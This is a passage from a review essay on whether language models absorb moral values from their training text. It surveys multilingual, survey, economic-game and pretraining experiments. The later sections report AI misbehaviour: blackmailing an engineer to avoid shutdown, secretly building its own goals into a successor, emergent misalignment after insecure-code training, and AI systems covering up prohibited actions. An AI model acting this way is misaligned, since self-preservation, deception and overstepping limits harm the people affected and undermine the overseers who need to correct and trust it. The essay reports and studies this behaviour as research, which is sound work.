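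It is also not entirely clear which model Fitz studied. The paper doesn't name it, and describes it both as the foundation model behind ChatGPT and as an embedding model based on GPT-3.5. The size of its vectors matches text-embedding-ada-002, which OpenAI released in December 2022. OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model* (2022) presents this as a separate product for search and comparison, with vectors of 1,536 numbers. OpenAI's page for *text-embedding-ada-002* calls it an improved version of its "ada embedding model" and does not mention GPT-3.5.

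If this was the model, Fitz examined the output of a program that does not write text. The vectors could still show what a network learns from large amounts of writing. They could even be better evidence of that than the 2022 results, because *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) reports that OpenAI trained earlier text embeddings on unlabelled data, although the announcement of the newer model does not describe its training. But Fitz's vectors would not come from inside ChatGPT, so his statements about "neuronal activation" in its layers would have no direct support.

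The most direct test of whether the sentences fall into two natural regions would leave out the fairness vector. Fitz could have clustered the original 1,536-number vectors and then checked the labels. If the fair and unfair sentences still formed separate groups, the division would come from the embeddings rather than from the graph. With this list of sentences, though, the groups might simply separate affection from violence rather than fair from unfair.

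## Whose values the text carries

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from English, but the argument from language is about people in general. Izzidien interpreted similar results from two English corpora as a sign of a universal social bias. Testing that claim requires text from other languages, countries and periods. The result also depends on whose writing each corpus includes.

Izzidien argues for universality on the grounds that nobody, in any culture, wants to be harmed. Customs can still differ, as in the golden-rule scenario about tea and hot meals.

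The argument is weakest in assuming that what people write reflects what they want, because the
victims of a harm are often not the people who describe it. Suppose a town drives out a minority, and the local newspaper praises the men who did it as responsible citizens. The families did not want to leave, but if they published nothing, "expel" would be close to "responsible" in word vectors trained on the town's writing. Izzidien and colleagues concede this problem with their example about skin colour.

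Writers everywhere might also agree about core harms, such as killing a stranger for money, but disagree about matters such as abortion or sex before marriage. Many tests mostly cover one or the other, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their results.

### A moral direction in five languages

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues applied MoralDirection, the Darmstadt group's line from wrong to right, to Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin Chinese. They translated the verbs and questions by machine. They used a separate model trained only on each language, and also used XLM-R, a model trained on many languages together, for all five. All of these models are encoders, not assistants.

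Averaging the models' word vectors gave erratic results, so the researchers trained the models further on labelled sentence pairs, following SBERT. The table shows how closely the moral scores matched people's ratings before and after this training.

| Language | Single-language model, before | Single-language model, after | XLM-R, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | -0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
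| Czech | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| German | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

After the extra training, the five single-language models also correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.92, roughly what a universal association would produce. But every row uses the same human ratings, from the online participants in the Darmstadt group's study, and nobody had collected ratings from Arabic or Czech speakers. The 0.81 for Czech therefore doesn't show that the Czech model agrees with Czech speakers.

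Some of the similarity between languages may also come from the sentence pairs. All five languages used versions of one English dataset, and most of the agreement with people appeared only after the models were trained on them. Hämmerl and colleagues found even higher correlations between languages in an existing version of XLM-R trained on translated sentences, and they regard that similarity as largely artificial.

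Differences between languages can be equally misleading. When the researchers scored film subtitles, XLM-R gave the German for "pure poison" a good score of 0.65, probably because the German word for poison is "Gift". It gave the German for "I'll strangle you!" 0.90. The researchers read the sentence pairs with the largest gaps between languages and concluded that these gaps usually came from errors in the models rather than from culture.

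They also scored the models on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which the Facebook study used. No model reproduced the average pattern of answers from people in the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic or China. The human samples were mostly from universities, though, and answers varied more within each Western country than between countries. The models seem to have learned a rough scale from bad to good in every language, but not how the speakers of those languages differ.

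### The same questions in different languages

Newer studies ask models for moral judgements directly. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found that the judgements changed substantially with the language. Prompts in English generally matched people's judgements best, even judgements from Chinese sources. If a model took on the values of each language's speakers, Chinese prompts should have matched Chinese people's judgements best.

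Models may understand English better than other languages, which would hide any closer fit between their judgments in a language and those of its speakers. But the study also found that changing the language changed the models' verdicts more than the moral concepts in their reasoning, which did not become correspondingly specific to the speakers' culture.

A model tested in Chinese may also reason in another language, which can affect its judgements. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the language of a dilemma separately from the language in which a model had to give its reasons, so a model might read a dilemma in English and reason about it in Chinese. Across 13 models, the language of the reasons accounted for about twice as much variation in the judgements as the language of the dilemma. The method requires models to follow instructions,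 which base models do poorly, so it is mainly useful for studying assistants.

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The preferences of models, including Llama 3, varied between languages and sometimes differed greatly from people's.

These results don't contradict the agreement that Hämmerl and colleagues found, because the questions are different. The Moral Machine has no harmless option, so two people can disagree about whom the car should hit while both think that hitting anyone is terrible. MoralDirection's verbs include "smile" and "kill", and in most languages few writers are likely to rate "kill" as the better act. The evidence so far is compatible with a shared association for core harms, but it gives no reason to expect one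 for contested acts.

### Which countries the answers resemble

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, politics, trust, family and corruption. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put its questions to a model they call simply "GPT", through OpenAI's API, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They compared these with answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries. After cleaning the data, they had 262 variables.

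For each country, the researchers calculated the correlation between people's average answers and the model's. They then compared these correlations with an existing measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 countries that measure covered, the correlation was -0.70, meaning that the model tended to resemble a country less the more culturally distant it was from the United States. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance.

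The model's answers were closest overall to those of the United States and Uruguay, and among the farthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Atari and colleagues describe this as a bias towards "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. Resemblance correlated even more strongly with national income per head and the United Nations' Human Development Index (0.85 for each) than with distance from America, so wealth may explain part of the apparent effect of distance.

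However, the model's answers did not fully match those of an average American. In a principal component analysis, the model was an outlier on the third and fourth components, where it did not closely resemble any country.

Other comparisons with surveys give similar results. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, four of them chat models. The values in the models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked one multilingual model for moral and civic judgements in several languages and compared the answers with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The answers varied by language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries, and they matched WEIRD countries best.

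This tilt could come from the training text or from post-training. Atari and colleagues think the text is the most likely cause, but tests on a model that may already have had post-training can't separate the two.

Base models provide better evidence. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* tested a 2021 version of the base GPT-3 by having it summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. One summary recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. The researchers interpreted the summaries by reading them, so the study illustrates an American slant more than it measures one, but it shows that text prediction alone can produce such a slant.

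*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared language models, including the base model GPT-2 Large, with global surveys of moral opinion. The models tended to understate the differences between countries and to treat most topics as more acceptable than people did. Multilingual models matched the surveys no better than the others, so adding languages to a corpus does not by itself give a model the views of the people who speak them.

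*Emulate or Estimate?*, a 2026 comparison of base and post-trained models, argues that base models are better for simulating people in text. But all its human data come from a panel of Americans, so it doesn't show whether base models are also better at representing people in other countries.

Even matching a country's average answers would not show that a model reflects its people's values. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons treated the answers to different questions as independent. A model could match a country's average religiousness and average tolerance of divorce, yet combine strict religious views with acceptance of divorce when hardly anyone there holds both.

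The main limitation of these surveys for the argument from language is that many of their questions were included because societies answer them differently. The comparisons therefore show whose views a model tends to match where people disagree, but provide little evidence about whether people everywhere condemn robbing a neighbour. It would help to calculate the same correlations separately for questions about theft or assault and for questions about divorce or religion.

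### How filters choose the speakers

Developers train language models on only part of what people write. They start with whatever is online and discard most of what looks like poor text, often with an automatic quality filter.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web. A page scores highly if it resembles the books, Wikipedia and the popular pages, so those sources become the standard for judging everyone else's writing.

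That standard favours some speakers over others. In OpenWebText, the public copy of the Reddit-based collection, 1% of web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and British and American news sites were among the largest sources. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

To find out whose writing the filter prefers, Gururangan and colleagues applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They then used regression to estimate how a newspaper's average score depended on the school and its surroundings. Any of the following raised the score by about one percentage point, with the other factors held constant:

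- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more local adults with a college degree
- local home values twice as high

Each effect is small, but they add up. For example, two hypothetical schools are the same size and type. One is in a wholly urban county, where 60% of nearby adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The other is in a wholly rural county, where the figures are 15% and $100,000. The regression predicts that the urban school's newspaper will score about 13 percentage points higher. Together, the factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural newspapers still score well.

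The filter's scores also depend on subject and style. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Pieces that used words such as "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. This may matter for pro-social associations, because people usually thank, apologise and complain in the first and second person. But news from unreliable outlets scored no worse than news from reliable ones.

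Blocklists, which delete pages containing listed words, also exclude some speakers. Gururangan and colleagues cite the audit of C4, the cleaned web corpus, as evidence that this filtering disproportionately removes writing by and about minority groups. The corpus then loses writing by some of the people best placed to say that mistreating those groups is wrong.

Gururangan and colleagues did not train one language model on the filtered text and another on the rest, so none of this shows that a filter changes a model's values. *One Model, Many Morals* examines the link between data and judgement somewhat more directly. It traces the models' moral reasoning with OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in training data that match a model's output. The cultural origin of the matching passages varied substantially with the language of the answer, although the models copied little text directly.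 A match can't prove that the passage caused the judgement.

### Models that have read only old text

Training a model only on text from before a set date is the closest thing to an experiment on whether models take on their speakers' values, because it changes the speakers while keeping the training method much the same.

Several such models appeared in 2025 and 2026. Economic historians in Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cut-off years from 1913 to 1946. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) announced Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) extends the approach to Polish text from before 1918.

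Old text does not come from a fair sample of people in the past. About 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, so it reflects people who could publish a book that a university library then kept. *History LLMs*, by Ranke-4B's makers Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, passes on a similar warning that these models inherit the inequalities in which records survived and which were digitised. The three also write that models with a fixed cut-off reproduce a period's moral judgements more reliably, but they give no measurements.

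Talkie's speakers also span a long period. According to *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Talkie may name either Herbert Hoover or James Buchanan as the current president, although Buchanan left office in 1861. Its training data also includes some later text, since Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

There is good evidence that the old text affects such a model's predictions. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, scored models by the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. The base version of Talkie did best. Models trained mostly on recent text sometimes did worse than random guessing at filling gaps in old passages, because they could assign higher probabilities to modern-sounding answers than to the authentic ones. The benchmark measures style and knowledge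 as well as attitudes, so these results show only that a model's predictions follow its corpus.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues test social values more directly in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). They mainly wanted to know whether talking to Talkie would change how people today see the morality of the past. To prepare, they turned 12 survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. For each sentence, they sampled 25 completions from Talkie and 25 from GPT-5.5, plus one from each model that always took the most probable next word.

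The two models gave opposing answers to 10 of the 12 questions. Asked about marriage between people of different races, for instance, Talkie answered that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Izzidien and colleagues worried about text of this sort, and a model trained on it did produce the corresponding judgement.

The figure of 10 out of 12 overstates how much the models disagree about morality in general. Yakura and colleagues describe the questions as a sample of contested positions, and they drew four from a list of questions on which American opinion had shifted most. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial answers, so the researchers restricted it to two possible verdicts.

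They checked Talkie's answers to eight of the questions against the oldest available Gallup polls, and the answers matched majority opinion on five. Coin tosses would match at least five 36% of the time. The polls also date from the mid-1930s to the 1960s, after most of the text Talkie was trained on, so this is a poor test of whether its answers reflect the views of people in 1930.

It is also unclear which version of Talkie answered, because one appendix describes it as instruction-tuned and another as having no instruction tuning. The difference matters because Talkie's post-training gave its behaviour a modern influence, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge. They began with old etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but then used Claude, Anthropic's modern assistant, to judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it.

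GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in size and post-training as well as in training text, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the speakers. Levine and colleagues have a much better control, a "modern twin" with the same architecture as Talkie but trained on recent web pages. Their published comparisons cover language understanding, numeracy and knowledge. Asking the base versions of Talkie and its twin the same moral questions would show far more clearly how the change of speakers affects the answers.

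Those questions should include core harms, which the 12 leave out. None of the 12 is about whether it is wrong to rob someone or good to help a stranger, and Talkie and GPT-5.5 might well agree on both. Talkie's answer about the death penalty is weak evidence of this. It calls execution for murder justifiable because murder is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". Hardly anyone today would dispute that murder is dreadful, even though many would reject execution as the punishment.

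## Whether associations learned from text govern how models behave

Experiments on behaviour show that pretraining text can have a lasting influence on what a model does, but they contradict Fitz's stronger claim that a model's representations of fair and unfair acts determine how it behaves. If that claim were right, a model that had learned from its corpus that people praise sharing would tend to share, and its developers would have little left to do.

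### Kind and cruel characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes a story that the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a senior job. David, who secretly wants the job himself, has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions. He gives her a lukewarm reference.

David has a dilemma only because helping Linda is the decent thing to do, so the model used what it had learned about decency to describe a selfish act.

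Marks and colleagues use such examples to explain how assistants work. In their view, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines when someone uses the product. The assistant's conduct, in their view, depends on which character the model has settled on. They are unsure how complete this account is.

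Fitz is right that representations affect behaviour. Earlier work that Marks and colleagues cite found patterns of activity inside a model that were strong when it processed text by sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people. When researchers added one of these patterns to the model's activity, the Assistant showed the same trait. Anthropic's *persona vectors* also describes patterns that control a model's character traits. But a model trained on varied text has patterns for flattery as well as candour, so having these representations does not determine which ones will shape its behaviour.

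### How assistants divide money

The dictator game is an obvious test of a pro-social disposition. People give away 28.3% on average. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, ran the game on eight assistants, including older or smaller versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and repeated each ten times. Most assistants usually split the money equally. When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, although Alibaba's Qwen kept the larger share more often than the others. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave more than people did.

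Models that reason before answering are less generous. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four pairs of models, each with one model that reasons explicitly and one that does not, and ran each game 100 times. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

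| Models (without reasoning, with reasoning) | Dictator game, share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 49.6%, 42.0% | 95%, 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47.3%, 29.7% | 96%, 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8%, 27.6% | 3%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41.0%, 32.1% | 100%, 96% |

Two of the reasoning models have averages close to the human one, but their gifts are distributed differently. About a third of human dictators give nothing and many others split equally, whereas R1's gifts varied little from one trial to the next. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16% of trials and averaged 42.0% overall, so it must have given half on average in the rest.

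A model's generosity in one game also poorly predicts its behavior in another. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its money in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. It might be generous but distrustful, since expecting to be cheated is a reason to defect in a prisoner's dilemma but not a reason to keep money in a dictator game. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Qwen gave more than people did in the dictator game but contributed less than they did in a public goods game, where players pay into a fund that benefits everybody.

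In the most telling result for Fitz's claim, GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time in a public goods game when it answered directly, but only 33% of the time when Li and Shirado had it work through 15 reasoning steps first. Its weights were the same in both conditions, and so were any associations it had learned between fairness and praise. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one five-step example the last step included ensuring self-interest. The model could evidently produce a calculating player's reasoning as readily as a generous player's.

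Smaller changes also affect how much models give. Einwiller and colleagues found that the long system prompts (standing instructions) from DeepSeek's and xAI's products made several other companies' models more generous, while the one from Claude had little effect. Gemini gave away far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave more after researchers induced sadness in them than in a neutral state, and the researchers expect the same of people. Models without reasoning showed weaker and less consistent effects.

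The games provide little evidence that the equal splits come from the corpus. The dollars are imaginary and the model has nothing to spend them on, so it loses nothing by giving half away. It may simply be answering how a decent person would divide the money. The results fit that interpretation quite well, because the models without reasoning gave close to what people call fair, which is much more than people actually give. This pattern could come from a corpus that records what people approve of in print, or from developers who reward agreeable answers.

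Comparing base models with assistants would help separate these explanations, but Li and Shirado tested only assistants, as did Einwiller and colleagues. Einwiller and colleagues say possible causes include biases from training, a lack of self-interest and a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer, and they acknowledge that these are hard to isolate.

### Changing what a model reads

Changing a corpus and retraining the model is a better way to find out what the corpus contributes to behaviour. It is expensive, so few researchers have done it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI.

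The researchers trained one version of the model after removing text that discussed AI or portrayed non-human minds negatively, about 9% of the corpus. For two other versions, they kept the ordinary corpus and added documents amounting to about 1% of the training text. One set described AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other described AIs behaving badly. Other language models wrote all the added documents, which included imitation news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

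Tice and colleagues tested each model by telling it that it was an AI assistant and giving it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. One action was "misaligned", meaning that it went against what the AI's developers intended. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can either build in its developers' goals or secretly build in its own. The added text included documents matching the scenarios that came from articles, but none matching those that came from textbooks.

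| Text used to train the base model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% is partly due to training on about 2,800 documents matched to each article question, in which an AI made the right choice. The drop was almost as large on the textbook questions, which are a fairer test. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, so the textbook questions were still fairly similar to the article questions.

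The figures for bad behaviour are less alarming than they seem because they are close to chance. Tice and colleagues presented the two options in both orders, so a model that ignored the content would pick the misaligned action half the time. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs picked it 51% of the time, and the ordinary model 45%. These are small models by current standards, and some of the 45% may reflect confusion rather than a tendency to misbehave.

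The model trained on almost no text about AI learned mainly from text about people and other subjects. It chose the acceptable action 69% of the time on the article questions and 78% on the textbook ones. This suggests that ordinary writing gives a model some lean towards good conduct, and that what people write about AI weakens it. However, the size of this lean is uncertain, because removing the text about AI also changed the mix of topics, and Tice and colleagues could train each version only once.

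The added documents affected the model's behavior much more than ordinary writing did because they described how an AI behaves. People have written a great deal online praising honesty and condemning treachery, yet a model trained on this writing still chose treachery in nearly half of the article scenarios. This is unsurprising on Marks and colleagues' account, in which the model already had information about what people admire but still needed to learn that the character it was playing was admirable.

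### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the versions identical post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the assistants with a system prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless. The assistant trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the one trained on the ordinary corpus. So the text a model is trained on before post-training can still have a large effect on how it behaves afterwards.

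After post-training, the assistant trained on the bad documents made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier to correct later. But they found a lasting increase in misaligned choices with some other ways of adding bad documents, so the timing may matter. Timing mattered less for the good documents. When they were added only in the last 1% of base training, the finished assistant made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout.

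These figures probably understate what post-training can do. The safety examples that Tice and colleagues used were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, but the test covered deception and power-seeking. With better-matched examples, post-training might have closed more of the gap. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning, which the leading companies now use heavily.

Post-training can also shift values in ways that have nothing to do with the examples. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured when models' expressed values changed during post-training and by how much. They created artificial preference data so that they could control which values it favoured, then trained models on it with several algorithms. The algorithms led to different values even when the data were the same. A model's values are therefore not a simple copy of its text, whether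 the text comes from the web or from developers. (How reinforcement learning makes some traits more common is still an open research question, for which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way of measuring the pressures involved.)

Training can change a model's generosity without making it more pessimistic about other people. *Social Priors* (2026) compares original models with copies given pro-social or antisocial training, in a game where a player sends money and hopes to get some back. The original OLMo, an open model, sent a stranger $2.3, the pro-social copy sent $3.4, and the antisocial copy sent $1.1. Yet the antisocial copy expected slightly more money back ($13.2 against $12.6). In the study's other models, the pro-social copies expected more back and sent more.

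### Narrow training that spreads

A little unrelated training can disturb a model's good behavior, which suggests that the corpus does not give models a stable disposition to behave well. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The models began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment. The training examples contained only the code and did not mention these goals.

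Other kinds of bad advice have a similar effect. OpenAI researchers studied a model that misbehaved more broadly after it was trained to give inaccurate health information. To find the internal features responsible, they took good and bad continuations of the same text and measured how much each feature contributed to the difference. They then strengthened or weakened the features and checked whether the model's behaviour changed, because a feature can be active during bad behaviour without causing it.

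One possible explanation of emergent misalignment is that models learn from text which traits tend to occur together. In stories and news reports, people who sabotage their customers' software are rarely kind in other ways, so evidence of one vice raises the probability of others. Marks and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, suggesting that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

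Two further results suggest that models learn from text to link things the same speaker would say, and that links between kinds of good or bad conduct are only one case of this. Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, but not when the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code, presumably because a helpful person would also write it when asked. In another experiment, training a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, which are neither good nor bad, led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

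The other reading is that a model's behaviour remains easy to redirect after it has learned from text. The same experiments support this reading, since a narrow set of examples was enough to turn a polite assistant hostile. Tice and colleagues also found that alignment pretraining, which used documents about well-behaved AIs, did not prevent emergent misalignment.

These two readings are compatible, and the first helps to explain the second. Training on insecure code affects more than the code a model writes because the model's traits are linked, so a developer who changes one trait can change many others. The links come from the corpus, but they can spread bad traits as well as good ones, so they don't ensure that a model will behave well.

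The cluster is also looser than the most dramatic examples suggest. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the spread of misalignment as broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They found signs that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how well it would answer afterwards. This was true of base models as well as assistants, so part of the pattern seems to come from pretraining.

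### Training that teaches good conduct

If bad conduct spreads from narrow examples, good conduct might too. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In some of these tests, an AI discovers that an engineer is having an affair and can blackmail him into not shutting it down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of such behaviour in Claude 4. They concluded that its safety training had left gaps because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In unfamiliar situations, the model tended to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. Post-training had attached good conduct to the character of Claude, so misbehaviour was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

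Training on examples of good behaviour helped much more when the examples included the assistant's reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant made the same choice in both sets, so the further improvement came from the added reasoning.

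A less similar set of examples produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The examples are conversations in which a user faces a moral dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. None of them involves an AI under threat of shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues generated the conversations in several steps. In the last, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's "constitution", a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

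According to the argument from language, models learn which acts people approve of and why. Advising somebody else to act well expresses similar knowledge, and the advice experiment shows that such knowledge can change what a model does when it has to choose for itself. The model had presumably read a great deal of moral advice on the web without this effect, but in the experiment the advice came from the Assistant, the character whose conduct the researchers wanted to change.

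Stories and documents work in a similar way. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on text about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, but this was a weak test because the researchers chose tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

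What a model learns from text can still differ from how it behaves. After this training, a model's answers depended on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. It described Claude's values better than it adopted them. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished model that did very well on Anthropic's tests of misbehaviour.

Training a model to behave well also often fails to improve its behaviour in situations very different from the training examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios similar to the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also writes that Claude and other AI systems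 have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

The two kinds of experiment use different standards of success, so it is not quite fair to conclude from them that bad conduct spreads more easily than good conduct. A model counts as emergently misaligned if it gives shocking answers to some questions, whereas developers want good training to prevent bad conduct almost everywhere. Even if both kinds of training spread equally far, only the bad training would look like it had succeeded.

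### How much credit belongs to the corpus

An assistant learns to tell good conduct from bad mostly from its pretraining corpus. Base models already make the distinction, and the advice experiment probably would not have worked so well with so little text if Claude had been learning about ethics from scratch.

Text from the web explains less of the assistant's tendency to act on that distinction. Tice and colleagues come closest to estimating how much. They tested small models on two-option questions about AI misbehaviour, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed chose the better option in roughly 70 to 80% of cases. Including the usual discussion of AI lowered this to 55 to 60%, while adding documents written to improve the model's choices raised it above 90%. Results from such a narrow test don't measure the share of an assistant's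 virtue that comes from the web.

The training documents that improved conduct most in these experiments were written to order by language models and express values that developers selected. Human writers contributed to the improvement only indirectly, because the models that produced the documents had learned from human writing what an honest or considerate character is like.

There is too little evidence to say how much of the models' generosity comes from ordinary text and how much from post-training. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could run dictator games on each version before and after post-training, with either a person or an AI assistant as the dictator in the prompt. If the base models already split the money equally in both roles, much of the assistants' fairness would come from ordinary text. If they gave like human dictators when playing a person,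 and gave half only after post-training, most of it would come from the developers' post-training.
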